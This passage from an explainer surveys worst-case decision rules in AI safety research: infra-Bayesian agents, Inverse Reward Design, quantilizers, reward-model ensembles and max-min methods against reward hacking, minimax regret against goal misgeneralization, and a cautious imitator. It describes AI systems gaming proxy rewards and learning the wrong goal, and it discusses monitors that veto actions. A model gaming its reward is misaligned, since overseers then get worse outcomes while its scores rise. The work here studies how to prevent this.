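Here β limits the total error of the estimates, α limits the total amount by which they overstate the reward, and δ is the chance that either limit fails.

Accurate estimates can keep overstating the reward when hypotheses are imprecise, whereas with ordinary hypotheses they do not do so for long. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is always consistent with the hypothesis, but the agent receives 0.1 less than it predicted every time.

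Appel and Kosoy prevent this with an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds conflict with it. Another bettor makes money whenever the market overstates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep winning and the errors must stay small. With δ at 0.01, β is about 12 for 1,000 hypotheses and only about 19 for a million. The limit on overstated reward is about 0.047 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.0047 after a million.

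The coefficient also largely determines which classes are learnable, meaning that some algorithm's regret grows no faster than N raised to some power below 1. A class is learnable if accurate estimation is possible and dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε. It is not learnable if dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every such power.

Appel and Kosoy improve two earlier bounds. The second row of the table concerns robust Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to a set of possible distributions over the next state and reward. The number of states is s, the number of actions is a, the number of steps in an episode is H, and the number of episodes is N. The entries omit constants and logarithmic factors.

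| Setting | Earlier bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's linear bandits | D_Z² · (1/S + 1) · R · √(D_W · N) | D_Z · (1/S + 1) · R · √(D_W · N) |
| Robust Markov decision processes | H² · (s · a)^(1/3) · N^(2/3) | H · √(s³ · a · N) |

The new bandit bound is ten times smaller when the hypotheses have ten dimensions. In the other setting, Appel and Kosoy's bound has one fewer factor of H only because they limit the total reward in an episode. Apart from that factor, their bound is smaller only when the number of episodes N exceeds s⁷ · a, or 20 million for s = 10 states and a = 2 actions. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve regret that grows with √N.

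These results depend on comparing the agent with a modest standard, the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. Researchers who study adversarial environments usually measure regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight, but Appel and Kosoy cite earlier work showing that this kind of regret must grow exponentially with episode length in some robust Markov decision processes. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) likewise describes the worst-case value of the true hypothesis as an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight. An agent can meet this standard and still miss much of the available reward. If its only hypothesis is that one arm gives a reward between 0.4 and 0.9 and another gives 0.5, it can play the second arm forever with no regret by this standard, even if the first would have given 0.9 every time.

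### Unmodelled worlds and traps

A bad choice in one of these bandit rounds or episodes does not limit what the agent can do in the next, so the agent can recover from testing an optimistic hypothesis that turns out to be false. It could not recover in the earlier example of two permanent buttons, where every policy falls, in at least one of the two worlds, at least 0.5 per step short of the best policy for that world. A class that contains both worlds is therefore not learnable, and the guarantee does not apply to it.

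Cohen and Kosoy discussed this difference in 2020, when Cohen remarked that they had been thinking along similar lines. Kosoy replied that Cohen used pessimism to avoid traps but assumed realizability, while infra-Bayesianism dealt with non-realizability, which was, to a first approximation, a separate problem from traps. Cohen agreed that his results assumed realizability, but said that his agent and hers chose actions by similar rules, even though the two of them were proving very different things. Kosoy thought it might be possible to merge the two approaches, since both use maximin.

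Their agents also apply the worst case at different levels. Cohen and Hutter's agent takes the minimum across competing hypotheses, so it avoids an action if even one plausible hypothesis predicts it would go badly. Kosoy's bandit algorithm takes the minimum only within each hypothesis, then acts on the most promising hypothesis. It learns quickly as a result, but would be dangerous in a world with traps. Kosoy's work on traps, such as her delegating agent, relies on an advisor.

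### Strokes and meteors

Kosoy answered the earlier complaint about strokes and meteors by arguing that if some of the agent's hypotheses limit the chance of a disaster, the agent will learn one of them and plan accordingly. It would then assume the worst only about what it cannot learn.

This works well for harms the agent can survive. Suppose that each day it can work outdoors, which earns 1 in good weather and 0 in a storm, or stay inside and earn 0.5. Under one hypothesis, the chance of a storm is never above 10 percent, so working outdoors earns an expected 0.9 a day or more. Another sets no limit, so the agent can guarantee only 0.5 a day, by staying inside. The agent could work outdoors until the number of storms exceeds 10 percent of the days so far by more than 40, and then stay inside for good. If the first hypothesis is true, it will almost never stop within 1,000 days, so it averages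 at least about 0.9. If there is a storm every day, it stops after 45 days, having lost 22.5 compared with staying inside. That is the largest loss that any pattern of storms can cause, and over 1,000 days it lowers the agent's average only from 0.5 to about 0.48.

The agent cannot use this method if it can't recover from the first disaster. Suppose it must choose between working and sheltering, and a meteor strike would reduce the value of working to 0. One hypothesis limits the chance of a strike to 1 in 1,000, and the other sets no limit. Each mixture below lists the weight on the limited-risk hypothesis first, then the weight on the other.

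| | Limited risk | No limit | Mixture (0.8 and 0.2) | Mixture (0.4 and 0.6) | Knightian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.999 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Shelter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The agent works if the limited-risk hypothesis has slightly more than half the weight, but shelters under full Knightian uncertainty. Years without a strike would not refute the hypothesis that sets no limit on the risk, because that hypothesis allows a strike tomorrow even after a long quiet period. Kosoy's reply therefore requires the designer to assign probabilities to the hypotheses and give enough weight to one that limits the risk.

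If sheltering were useless against a meteor, the hypothesis that sets no limit would not affect the agent's choice, just as the earlier hypothesis that gave every action a value of 0 did not. Even if the limited-risk hypothesis had only 1 percent of the weight, work would score 0.00999 and shelter 0.005, so the agent would work. Appel pointed out that a hypothesis under which everything turns out wonderfully whatever the agent does also has no effect on the choice.

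An unlikely disaster can still justify a small precaution, such as calling one's parents. Suppose the call loses 0.001 in value on an ordinary day and gains 0.1 if a meteor is coming. An agent that gives the meteor 5 percent weight expects to gain 0.005 and lose about 0.001 by calling, so it calls and then goes to work.

### Why assume the worst and not the best?

In his summary of the theory for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah asked why the agent should assume the worst about what it cannot predict. As far as he could tell, best-case reasoning would give the same results if the other parts of the theory changed to match. Risk aversion seemed to him a weak justification, since risk-averse people do not literally plan for the worst case.

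Kosoy answered that best-case reasoning does not provide the guarantee. In the betting game, a best-case agent with no information about the odd bits would bet on all of them, expecting to earn 1 each time. If the bits all turned out to be 1, it would earn nothing, even though its hypothesis was true. Kosoy also mentioned an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, almost any guarantee designers might want can be expressed as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. She said that minimax regret also reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function.

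Shah then asked about evidence too weak to support a firm claim. If the odd bits come from another agent who seems to favour 1 slightly, a cautious person might place a small bet on 1. Kosoy replied that an agent with a credal set, whose utility is proportional to money, should always stake everything or nothing. At even odds, it stakes nothing if the chance of a 1 could be as low as 0.48, and everything if that chance is at least 0.52.

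Infradistributions with offsets can lead an agent to stake only part of its money. For example, one a-measure might give 1 a probability of 0.6, while another gives 0 a probability of 1 and has a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5. The agent bets a fraction x of its money on 1 at even odds, and its payoff is its final money divided by the most it could have had. The bet's values under the two a-measures are then 0.5 + 0.1x and 0.75 − 0.25x, and the lower of the two is highest when x is about 0.71.

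Shah was still unsure what facts about the world should determine such a set. Kosoy said that using a credal set amounts to a definite claim that the true distribution is inside it. With a more general infradistribution, the claim is graded, because the guaranteed utility varies with the true distribution.

### A restriction on the agent's values

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel) extends the theory to agents that treat themselves as part of the universe. A physicalist agent's hypothesis describes both the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. A calculation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. The agent locates itself by looking for its own source code among those programs.

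The agent's values also concern which programs are running and what they output, and it would count a person's life as a program. But the original theory allows only values that satisfy a monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse. So the agent cannot want a program not to run, even if the program is a life of misery. In Filan's interview, Kosoy called this the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. She also said that she and Appel had not yet proved any bounds on the agent's losses.

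The principle follows from worst-case choice and uncertainty about hidden detail. Any description of the universe might leave out a finer level where more programs are running, just as a description in terms of tennis balls leaves out atoms. The agent can therefore be certain that a program is running but never that it is not. Suppose an agent values a happy life at 1 and a miserable one at −1. One action runs only the happy program, as far as the agent can tell, and the other runs both. In the worst case, the miserable program is running somewhere even after the first action, so both actions are worth 0 and the agent has no reason to prevent the misery.

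*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes a repair called the conservative bridge transform. Two programs that each output 0 or 1 have four possible pairs of outputs. If the universe has run only the first program and got 1, the physical facts leave two pairs open, (1, 0) and (1, 1). The original transform also includes cases where only one pair remains open, meaning the second program has run too. The conservative transform starts from the cases that leave as many pairs open as the hypothesis allows, so it does not assume that extra programs are running.

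With this transform, the agent in the example can value the first action at 1 and the second at 0, so it prevents the misery. But it does so by ruling out the hidden programs that led to the monotonicity principle. If its description of physics is too coarse, it may conclude that nobody is suffering when a finer description would show that someone is.

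## Can the worst case be taken over human values?

A worst-case agent can take its minimum over utility functions instead of world-models, judging each plan by its lowest score under any plausible account of human values. Physical observations alone do not narrow the set of plausible accounts. A robot could map every lava field on Earth without learning whether its owner minds it driving through one. It has to learn that from people, and the reward function they wrote for it is one clue.

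### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat its stated reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, not as its definition. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava.

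The method assumes that the reward for a path ξ is a weighted sum w · φ(ξ). The features φ(ξ) might count how many grass cells the path crosses, and the weights w record how much each feature matters. Alice has true weights w* in mind but writes down weights w̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write down weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

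P(w̃ given w*) ∝ exp(κ · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

The average is over the paths that a robot following w̃ would take in training, and κ is Alice's skill at designing rewards in the robot's model of her. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over her true weights. The exact calculation is intractable for large sets of possible rewards. One approximation treats the training behaviour as κ demonstrations by Alice and infers her weights from them.

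No path in training crosses lava, so changing the true lava weight does not change the formula. The robot therefore learns nothing about that weight. Suppose it considers three values equally likely and must choose between a short route across two lava cells and a detour:

| Lava weight | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Average result | 1 | 0.7 |
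| Worst result | −1 | 0.7 |

A robot that maximises average reward takes the short route, because it acts as if it were sure that the lava weight was 0, the average of the three values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample weights from the posterior and choose the path with the best worst-case reward over the sample, which here is the detour.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid of target, grass, dirt and lava cells. Their training maps had 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and their test maps had 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell.

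In the two simpler versions, the robot had a direct indicator for each type of terrain. One version just added lava to the test maps. The other gave the robot two sensors that agreed throughout training, but one read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took its reward literally could mistake lava for a target. The worst-case robot allowed that Alice might care about either sensor's reading, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

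The two harder versions had no lava indicator. The robot observed each cell as 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. Alice wanted the reward to be 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the raw numbers, and in the other she trained a classifier to recognise the three familiar terrains and based the reward on its output.

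The worst-case robot avoided lava far better than the literal robot in the simpler versions, and the results with raw numbers were similar. Both robots did much worse with the classifier. The literal robot went wrong because the classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell as a target. The worst-case robot had a harder inference problem because it had to use a linear reward to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw numbers.

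The robot can look for the worst case once for the whole path or separately at each step. Searching at each step is more pessimistic, as it is in Cohen and Hutter's planning algorithm, but it worked substantially better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this was because they had only a limited sample of weights. A search at each step can use one sampled set of weights that penalises lava and another that penalises some other hazard, whereas a search over the whole path needs a single set that penalises both.

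The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The candidates must also include the true reward or something close to it. If the robot recorded terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would match what Alice wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any space of true rewards on which Bayesian inference is feasible, but a larger space helps only if it includes a good approximation to the true reward.

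### Utility functions have no common scale

Maximin compares scores from different utility functions. This makes sense for Cohen and Hutter's agent, because all its hypotheses predict the same reward signal. Utility functions that represent different possible human values have no such common scale. Adding a constant to one of them, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the preferences it represents but can change what a maximin agent does.

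| | First function | Second function | Worst score | First function plus 0.5 | New worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Action b | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The agent picks a with the original scores and b with the constant added, although the first function still scores a 0.3 higher than b and the second still scores b 0.3 higher than a. An agent that maximised a weighted average would make the same choice both times, because the constant would raise the averages of both options equally.

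Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dealt with this problem by measuring every reward relative to a reference point. But the choice of reference point can decide the outcome. If b is the reference, it scores 0 on both functions while a scores 0.3 and −0.3, so the agent picks b. If a is the reference, the agent picks a. In general, the agent leaves the reference option only for one that scores at least as high on every function in the set.

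They compared three reference points:

- With the starting state as the reference, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure about the reward.
- With the average features of its training behaviour as the reference, the robot tries to reproduce what it would have encountered in training.
- The last reference point depends on the rewards of all available paths, so the robot looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every sampled reward function.

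The training features worked best, which the researchers attributed to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with baseline features as one way to plan cautiously.

Minimax regret compares each action with the best available option under each function, so adding a constant to a function's scores has no effect. In the table, each action's largest regret is 0.3 both before and after the change. But regret still depends on how each function is scaled. If the first function's scores double, b's largest regret rises to 0.6 and the agent picks a. If the second function's scores double instead, it picks b.

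Designers could rescale each function so that its worst available option scores 0 and its best scores 1. Actions a and b would then tie, each with a worst score of 0. But the result would depend on which other options were available. Suppose a third action scores −2.7 on the first function and 0.5 on the second. It widens the first function's range so much that b's rescaled score on that function rises from 0 to 0.91. Since b still scores 1 on the second function, the agent picks b, even though nobody would want the third action.

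### Infrafunctions

Randomising can improve the worst case. If the agent takes a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3, each of the two original functions gives this lottery an expected score of 0.5, which is higher than the worst score of either action alone.

No single utility function can make an agent strictly prefer a lottery to every option in it, because the expected utility of a lottery is an average of its options' utilities. This is a problem for safety schemes that rely on random choice, because an agent with an ordinary utility function would have a reason to remove any randomness that sometimes led it to take inferior actions, if it could rewrite itself.

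Appel introduced infrafunctions in response to this problem. An infrafunction F gives each lottery μ a concave score, so a mixture of two lotteries never scores less than their average. Appel proved that, apart from some technical conditions on continuity, every infrafunction corresponds to a set S of utility functions:

F(μ) = the minimum over U in S of E_μ[U]

Each infrafunction corresponds to exactly one closed, convex and upper-complete set S. Upper-complete means that if a function is in the set, so is every function that is at least as high everywhere. Including these extra functions never changes the minimum. Infradistributions have the same structure with probabilities and utilities swapped, so their worst case is over probabilities.

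An agent with an infrafunction can also stick to its plan as it learns, provided it remembers how each utility function would have fared if events had turned out differently. Suppose a fair coin lands heads, and the agent would have earned 0.9 on the first function and 0.1 on the second after tails. It now has two actions:

| | First function after heads | Second function after heads | First function overall | Second function overall |
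|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action x | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Action y | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

If the agent considered only what happens after heads, it would choose y, which has a worst score of 0.30. Across both outcomes, x is better because its worst score is 0.30, against 0.20 for y. The agent chooses x because the second function would have scored badly after tails. Appel showed that an agent that updates in this way never expects to do better by adopting a different goal. However, as with infradistributions, its choice depends on what it would have done in situations that did not occur.

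### Compromise between utility functions

Scott Garrabrant, who studies geometric averages as a way to combine preferences, instead interprets a concave score as showing a capacity for compromise. If a person values a 50 percent chance of getting what they want at least half as much as getting it for certain, they have room to make a deal with someone who wants something else.

Two non-negative utility functions can be merged by taking their geometric mean, the square root of the product of their expected scores. The best lottery by this measure is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to divide the gains from an agreement. The geometric mean is also an infrafunction. Its worst case is over averages of the form

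½ · (t · U₁ + U₂ / t), for every t > 0

The minimum over t equals the geometric mean, so multiplying U₁ by a constant multiplies every lottery's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

With the original scores, both maximin and the geometric mean choose a with probability 2/3. Doubling the first function's scores lowers this probability to 1/9 under maximin but leaves it at 2/3 under the geometric mean. Adding 0.5 to the first function's scores instead makes both rules choose b with certainty. The geometric mean therefore doesn't depend on the units of the scores, but it still needs a zero point. In bargaining, the zero point is usually what each party gets if there is no deal, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for two theories of what one person values.

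Garrabrant also values the geometric mean because it limits the influence of functions with enormous scores. An ordinary average may not exist if an infinite sequence of utility functions has ever larger scores and the functions disagree about which of two outcomes is better. The geometric average does exist for infrafunctions that matter only up to rescaling.

### Quantilization as a worst-case rule

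A quantilizer is an agent that samples from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution, ranked by estimated utility. If q is 0.1, for example, it could consider the plans a person might make, keep the tenth it rates highest, and pick one of those at random. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in 2015 and showed that a quantilizer solves a maximin problem.

Let ν be the base distribution and U the estimated utility. The true utility is U − c, where c(x) is a hidden cost that is never negative. All the agent knows about this cost is that it averages at most k under the base distribution:

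Σ ν(x) · c(x) ≤ k

The agent chooses a distribution p over actions. Its expected hidden cost is

Σ p(x) · c(x) = Σ ν(x) · [p(x)/ν(x)] · c(x) ≤ k · (largest value of p(x)/ν(x))

An adversary can reach this limit by assigning all the harm to the action with the largest ratio. If that action has a probability of one in a thousand under the base distribution, its hidden harm could be 1,000k, and an agent that always took it would cause that much harm every time.

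Suppose the ratio can be at most t. The agent gets the highest estimated utility by giving the best action t times its base probability, then doing the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. It then covers the top 1/t of the base distribution, so it is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. If q is 0.1, no action is more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected hidden cost is at most ten times the base limit k.

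A smaller q gives a higher estimated utility but allows a larger hidden cost. The table assumes that estimated utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution and that k is 0.005.

| q | Expected estimate | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
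| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

The best q in this case is √(2k), which is 0.1. If k were 0.5 or more, the agent could do no better than imitate the base distribution. Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, which has a value of 0, and the agent chooses this if no q guarantees a higher value.

Appel generalised this result by changing how the agent measures the error in its estimate. A limit on the average error gives a quantilizer. A limit on the root-mean-square error gives an agent that favours each action in proportion to how far the action's estimated value exceeds a threshold, so an action that exceeds it by 0.3 gets three times the boost of one that exceeds it by 0.1. With a limit on the error of every action, the agent picks the action with the highest estimate among those with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

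These agents differ because the limits allow different amounts of error for rare actions. Suppose each limit is 0.005 and an action has a base probability of 1 in 10,000. The estimate for this action could be wrong by 50 under the first limit, 0.5 under the second, and 0.005 under the third.

### When hidden effects can be good

Ryan Carey examines when quantilization is the right response to a reward function that leaves something out. He divides the true reward into an explicit part, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit part, which the designer left out. He assumes that the implicit part averages at least −k when people act for themselves, reasoning that designers may forget some possible failures but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

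| Possible implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Any loss, but no gain | Quantilize |
| Losses up to c, any gain | Take the best action or imitate, depending on c and k |
| Any loss or gain | Imitate |

Quantilizers can fail when hidden gains are possible, because large gains in the base distribution can conceal equally large losses. Suppose half of people's usual actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000. The average is 0, so people appear to do no hidden harm. But if the explicit reward ranks all the harmful actions above the beneficial ones, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does 1,000 of hidden harm every time.

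Carey thinks a fully general, autonomous task probably belongs in the last row, since its distant effects could be extremely good or extremely bad. Quantilization might suit a more limited task if people have included everything important in either the explicit reward or their own behaviour, and if the agent would not crowd out large hidden benefits. Improving on people by a modest factor must also be enough, and the explicit reward must distinguish between actions well enough to make departing from imitation worthwhile. Carey considers it an open question whether any important task meets these conditions.

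The guarantee also depends on knowing k. If 1 in 1,000 plans in the base distribution would create a powerful, unrestricted new optimiser, and those plans have the highest estimated utility, they make up 1 percent of a quantilizer's choices at q = 0.1 and 10 percent at q = 0.01. The theorem still holds, but a k that included the harm from those plans might be too large for the guarantee to be useful. Observing the base policy long enough to estimate such a rare harm could be dangerous. A designer could instead apply an infrafunction to whole histories, so that the agent also counts what its creations do. However, this could give the agent a reason to keep people in familiar states.

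### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train a language model to score highly on a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. After a while, the scores may keep rising while the answers get worse. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether taking the worst case over several reward models would prevent this.

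They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label the data for five much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each. The five had the same data and settings but different random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25 percent of the data to imitate disagreement between people. They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

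One test had a language model with 1.4 billion parameters write up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest combined score. Combining scores by the mean, the minimum or a disagreement penalty improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. Generating more answers never lowered quality with the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy.

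In the other test, Coste and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum only reduced the problem, but also adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model eliminated it, with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and quality fell significantly.

Taking the minimum helps only if at least one reward model does not overrate a bad answer. The five models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data, so they may well share mistakes. An ensemble can also lack a common scale, because adding the same amount to all of a reward model's scores does not change how well it fits the comparisons it was trained on. The minimum therefore depends on how the developers align the models' scores.

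### Every reward that correlates with the stated one

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a far larger plausible set than five models. The set contains every reward function that has a given correlation r with the stated reward, called the proxy, over the situations a trusted reference policy encounters and the actions it takes. Each function must have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, which puts them all on a common scale.

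The lowest expected reward that any of these functions gives a policy π is

r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

Here m is the policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how far π departs from the reference policy. To calculate χ², one divides how often π takes each action in each situation by how often the reference policy does, subtracts 1, squares, and averages under the reference policy. A quantilizer limits the largest such ratio, while this formula penalises the ratio's average squared deviation from 1, much like Appel's agent with a limit on root-mean-square error.

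Suppose r is 0.4 and a policy's average proxy reward is 3. If χ² is 10, the worst case is about 0.28, so the policy is sure to beat the reference policy as long as the true reward is in the set. If χ² is 25, the worst case is about −2.5, so the policy could do worse than the reference policy. The formula does not apply to a policy that does things the reference policy never does, because the reward for those things could be arbitrarily bad.

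Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO, an earlier method that maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. They ran both methods in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and tomato watering, and on a language-model task, with five training runs in each. In the table, true reward is in each task's own units and worst-case reward is in standard deviations.

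| Task | True reward, reference policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

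The max-min method beat the reference policy on true reward in all five tasks. ORPO earned more true reward than the max-min method in three of them but did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic task. ORPO also had the advantage of settings chosen using the true reward, which developers would not have in practice. In the language-model task, an ensemble of reward models scored 16.12, below both methods.

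Max-min had a better worst case than ORPO in every environment, although a more carefully trained version of ORPO beat max-min on tomatoes, at −1.09. But every worst-case figure in the table is negative, while the reference policy scores exactly 0 by construction. A true maximin policy would score at least 0, because the agent could always copy the reference policy. The training therefore did not find the true maximin policy, and the theorem does not guarantee that any of these policies improves on the reference.

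Restricting the set to weighted sums of the proxy's own features gave positive worst cases, 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. When Liu and colleagues instead used the features of the true reward, such as commuting time in place of vehicle speed, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

The results also depended heavily on r. With r at 0.1, the most pessimistic setting, true reward was below the reference policy's in all four tasks for which Liu and colleagues report a full search. In the tomato task it was 0.13, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. They attribute this to excessive caution, but a perfectly cautious agent would have stayed close to the reference policy, so imperfect training is probably part of the explanation. Designers who don't know r could estimate it from a sample of true rewards. Liu and colleagues also suggest choosing the policy whose largest regret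 over the possible values of r is smallest.

### Regret and the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses regret to stop an agent from learning the wrong goal in training. Its example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese, and will then run past the cheese when the cheese is somewhere else.

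Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1 of every 1,000 training mazes and the most a mouse can earn in a maze is 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may well produce such a mouse. If the cheese is outside the corner in 95 percent of the mazes after training, and the mouse loses more than 0.5 in each of those, it loses more than 0.475 on average.

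Minimax regret avoids this by letting an adversary choose the training mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of what it could have earned. The adversary therefore moves the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can see which maze it is in, so some policy has no regret in any maze. A policy within 0.01 of this ideal then falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible reward, on average, in any mixture of the available mazes.

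Maximin does not give the same protection. If one maze has cheese that no mouse can reach, every policy earns 0 there, so the worst-case value is 0 whatever the mouse does in other mazes. Regret in that maze is also 0 for every policy, so an adversary that maximizes regret ignores that maze and chooses ones where the mouse could do better.

In grid-world experiments, standard training on randomly chosen environments led agents to pursue the wrong goal. Methods that search for environments with high regret were more robust, but they did not always find the minimax-regret policy. They sometimes produced the same failure, though the more advanced ones did so less often.

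The worst case here is over environments, and the designers must supply a correct reward in the rare situations the adversary finds. In the maze, this is easy because the designers know they want the mouse to find the cheese. In Lavaland, an adversary could put lava in Alice's training maps, but the robot would learn to avoid it only if her reward function penalised lava.

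## Can worst-case reasoning make an imitator or a monitor safer?

A system can use worst-case reasoning without having the goal of maximizing its worst-case outcome. An imitator, which tries to act as a particular person would, can deliberately underestimate how likely that person is to take each action and ask for help when its estimates conflict. A monitor, which checks the actions that another system proposes, can veto an action if at least one plausible hypothesis implies a high chance of harm.

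### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that learns from a mentor while acting in a world that never resets. Earlier theory let the learner start again after a mistake, but without resets a single mistake could change everything that follows.

Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, the imitator keeps a set of mentor-models and updates their weights only when the mentor acts. It has no reward and does not need to model the environment. At each step, it ranks the mentor-models by weight. A model enters the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. Cohen and Hutter's β instead sets a total weight that the whole set must exceed. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. These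 probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor to act with the remaining probability.

Suppose an assistant can reply to a message, wait, or delete it. Model A has weight 0.8 and model B has weight 0.2. With α at 0.1, both models are in the plausible set, because each has more than a tenth of the total weight.

| | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
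| Wait | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Delete | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ask the mentor | – | – | 0.3 |

An imitator that took a weighted average of the models would delete the message 6 percent of the time. The pessimistic imitator never deletes it without asking the mentor. If it asks and the mentor replies to the message, A gains weight because it gave replying a higher probability than B did. After three such answers in the same situation, B's weight is about 0.08, so B drops out of the set and the imitator copies A.

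If A is the mentor's true policy, the total chance of a reply is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.71, because the mentor replies in 70 percent of the cases where the imitator asks. The mentor acting alone would reply with probability 0.7. As long as the true policy is in the plausible set, asking with probability θ multiplies any action's probability by at most 1 + θ, so an action the mentor would never take still has probability zero.

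### What the bounds promise

Let w be the prior weight of the mentor's true policy, θₜ the probability of asking at step t, and |A| the number of actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

P(the true policy always stays in the plausible set) ≥ 1 − α/w

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The first result follows from the martingale argument behind the precedent theorem. The true policy's weight has at most an α/w chance of ever falling to α, and any model with a weight above α is in the set. The second result means that the probability of a query goes to zero, although the total number may still be infinite. The expected number of queries in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3).

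The second bound is very loose. Since α must be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴, so cutting the true policy's prior weight to a tenth makes the bound at least 10,000 times larger. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda do not know whether a better rate is possible.

In a small test, the imitator chose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency. There were about half a million mentor-models, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. A client quit if the evidence reached 100 to 1 that the recommendations did not match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client quit, and the imitator asked the mentor an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4 percent of the roughly 12,300 steps that involved a client request. If the models started with equal weights, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubed probabilities would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to constrain a run of 32,768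 steps.

Another theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of any bad event, based on how likely the event would have been if the mentor had always acted. It assumes that the environment and the mentor respond to an action the same way whoever chose it. This bound is also weak unless the mentor would never cause the event. With two actions, 100 steps, w at 0.5 and α at 0.005, it falls below 1 only if the mentor's chance of causing the event is less than about 10⁻⁹²⁰⁰.

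### Treacherous models

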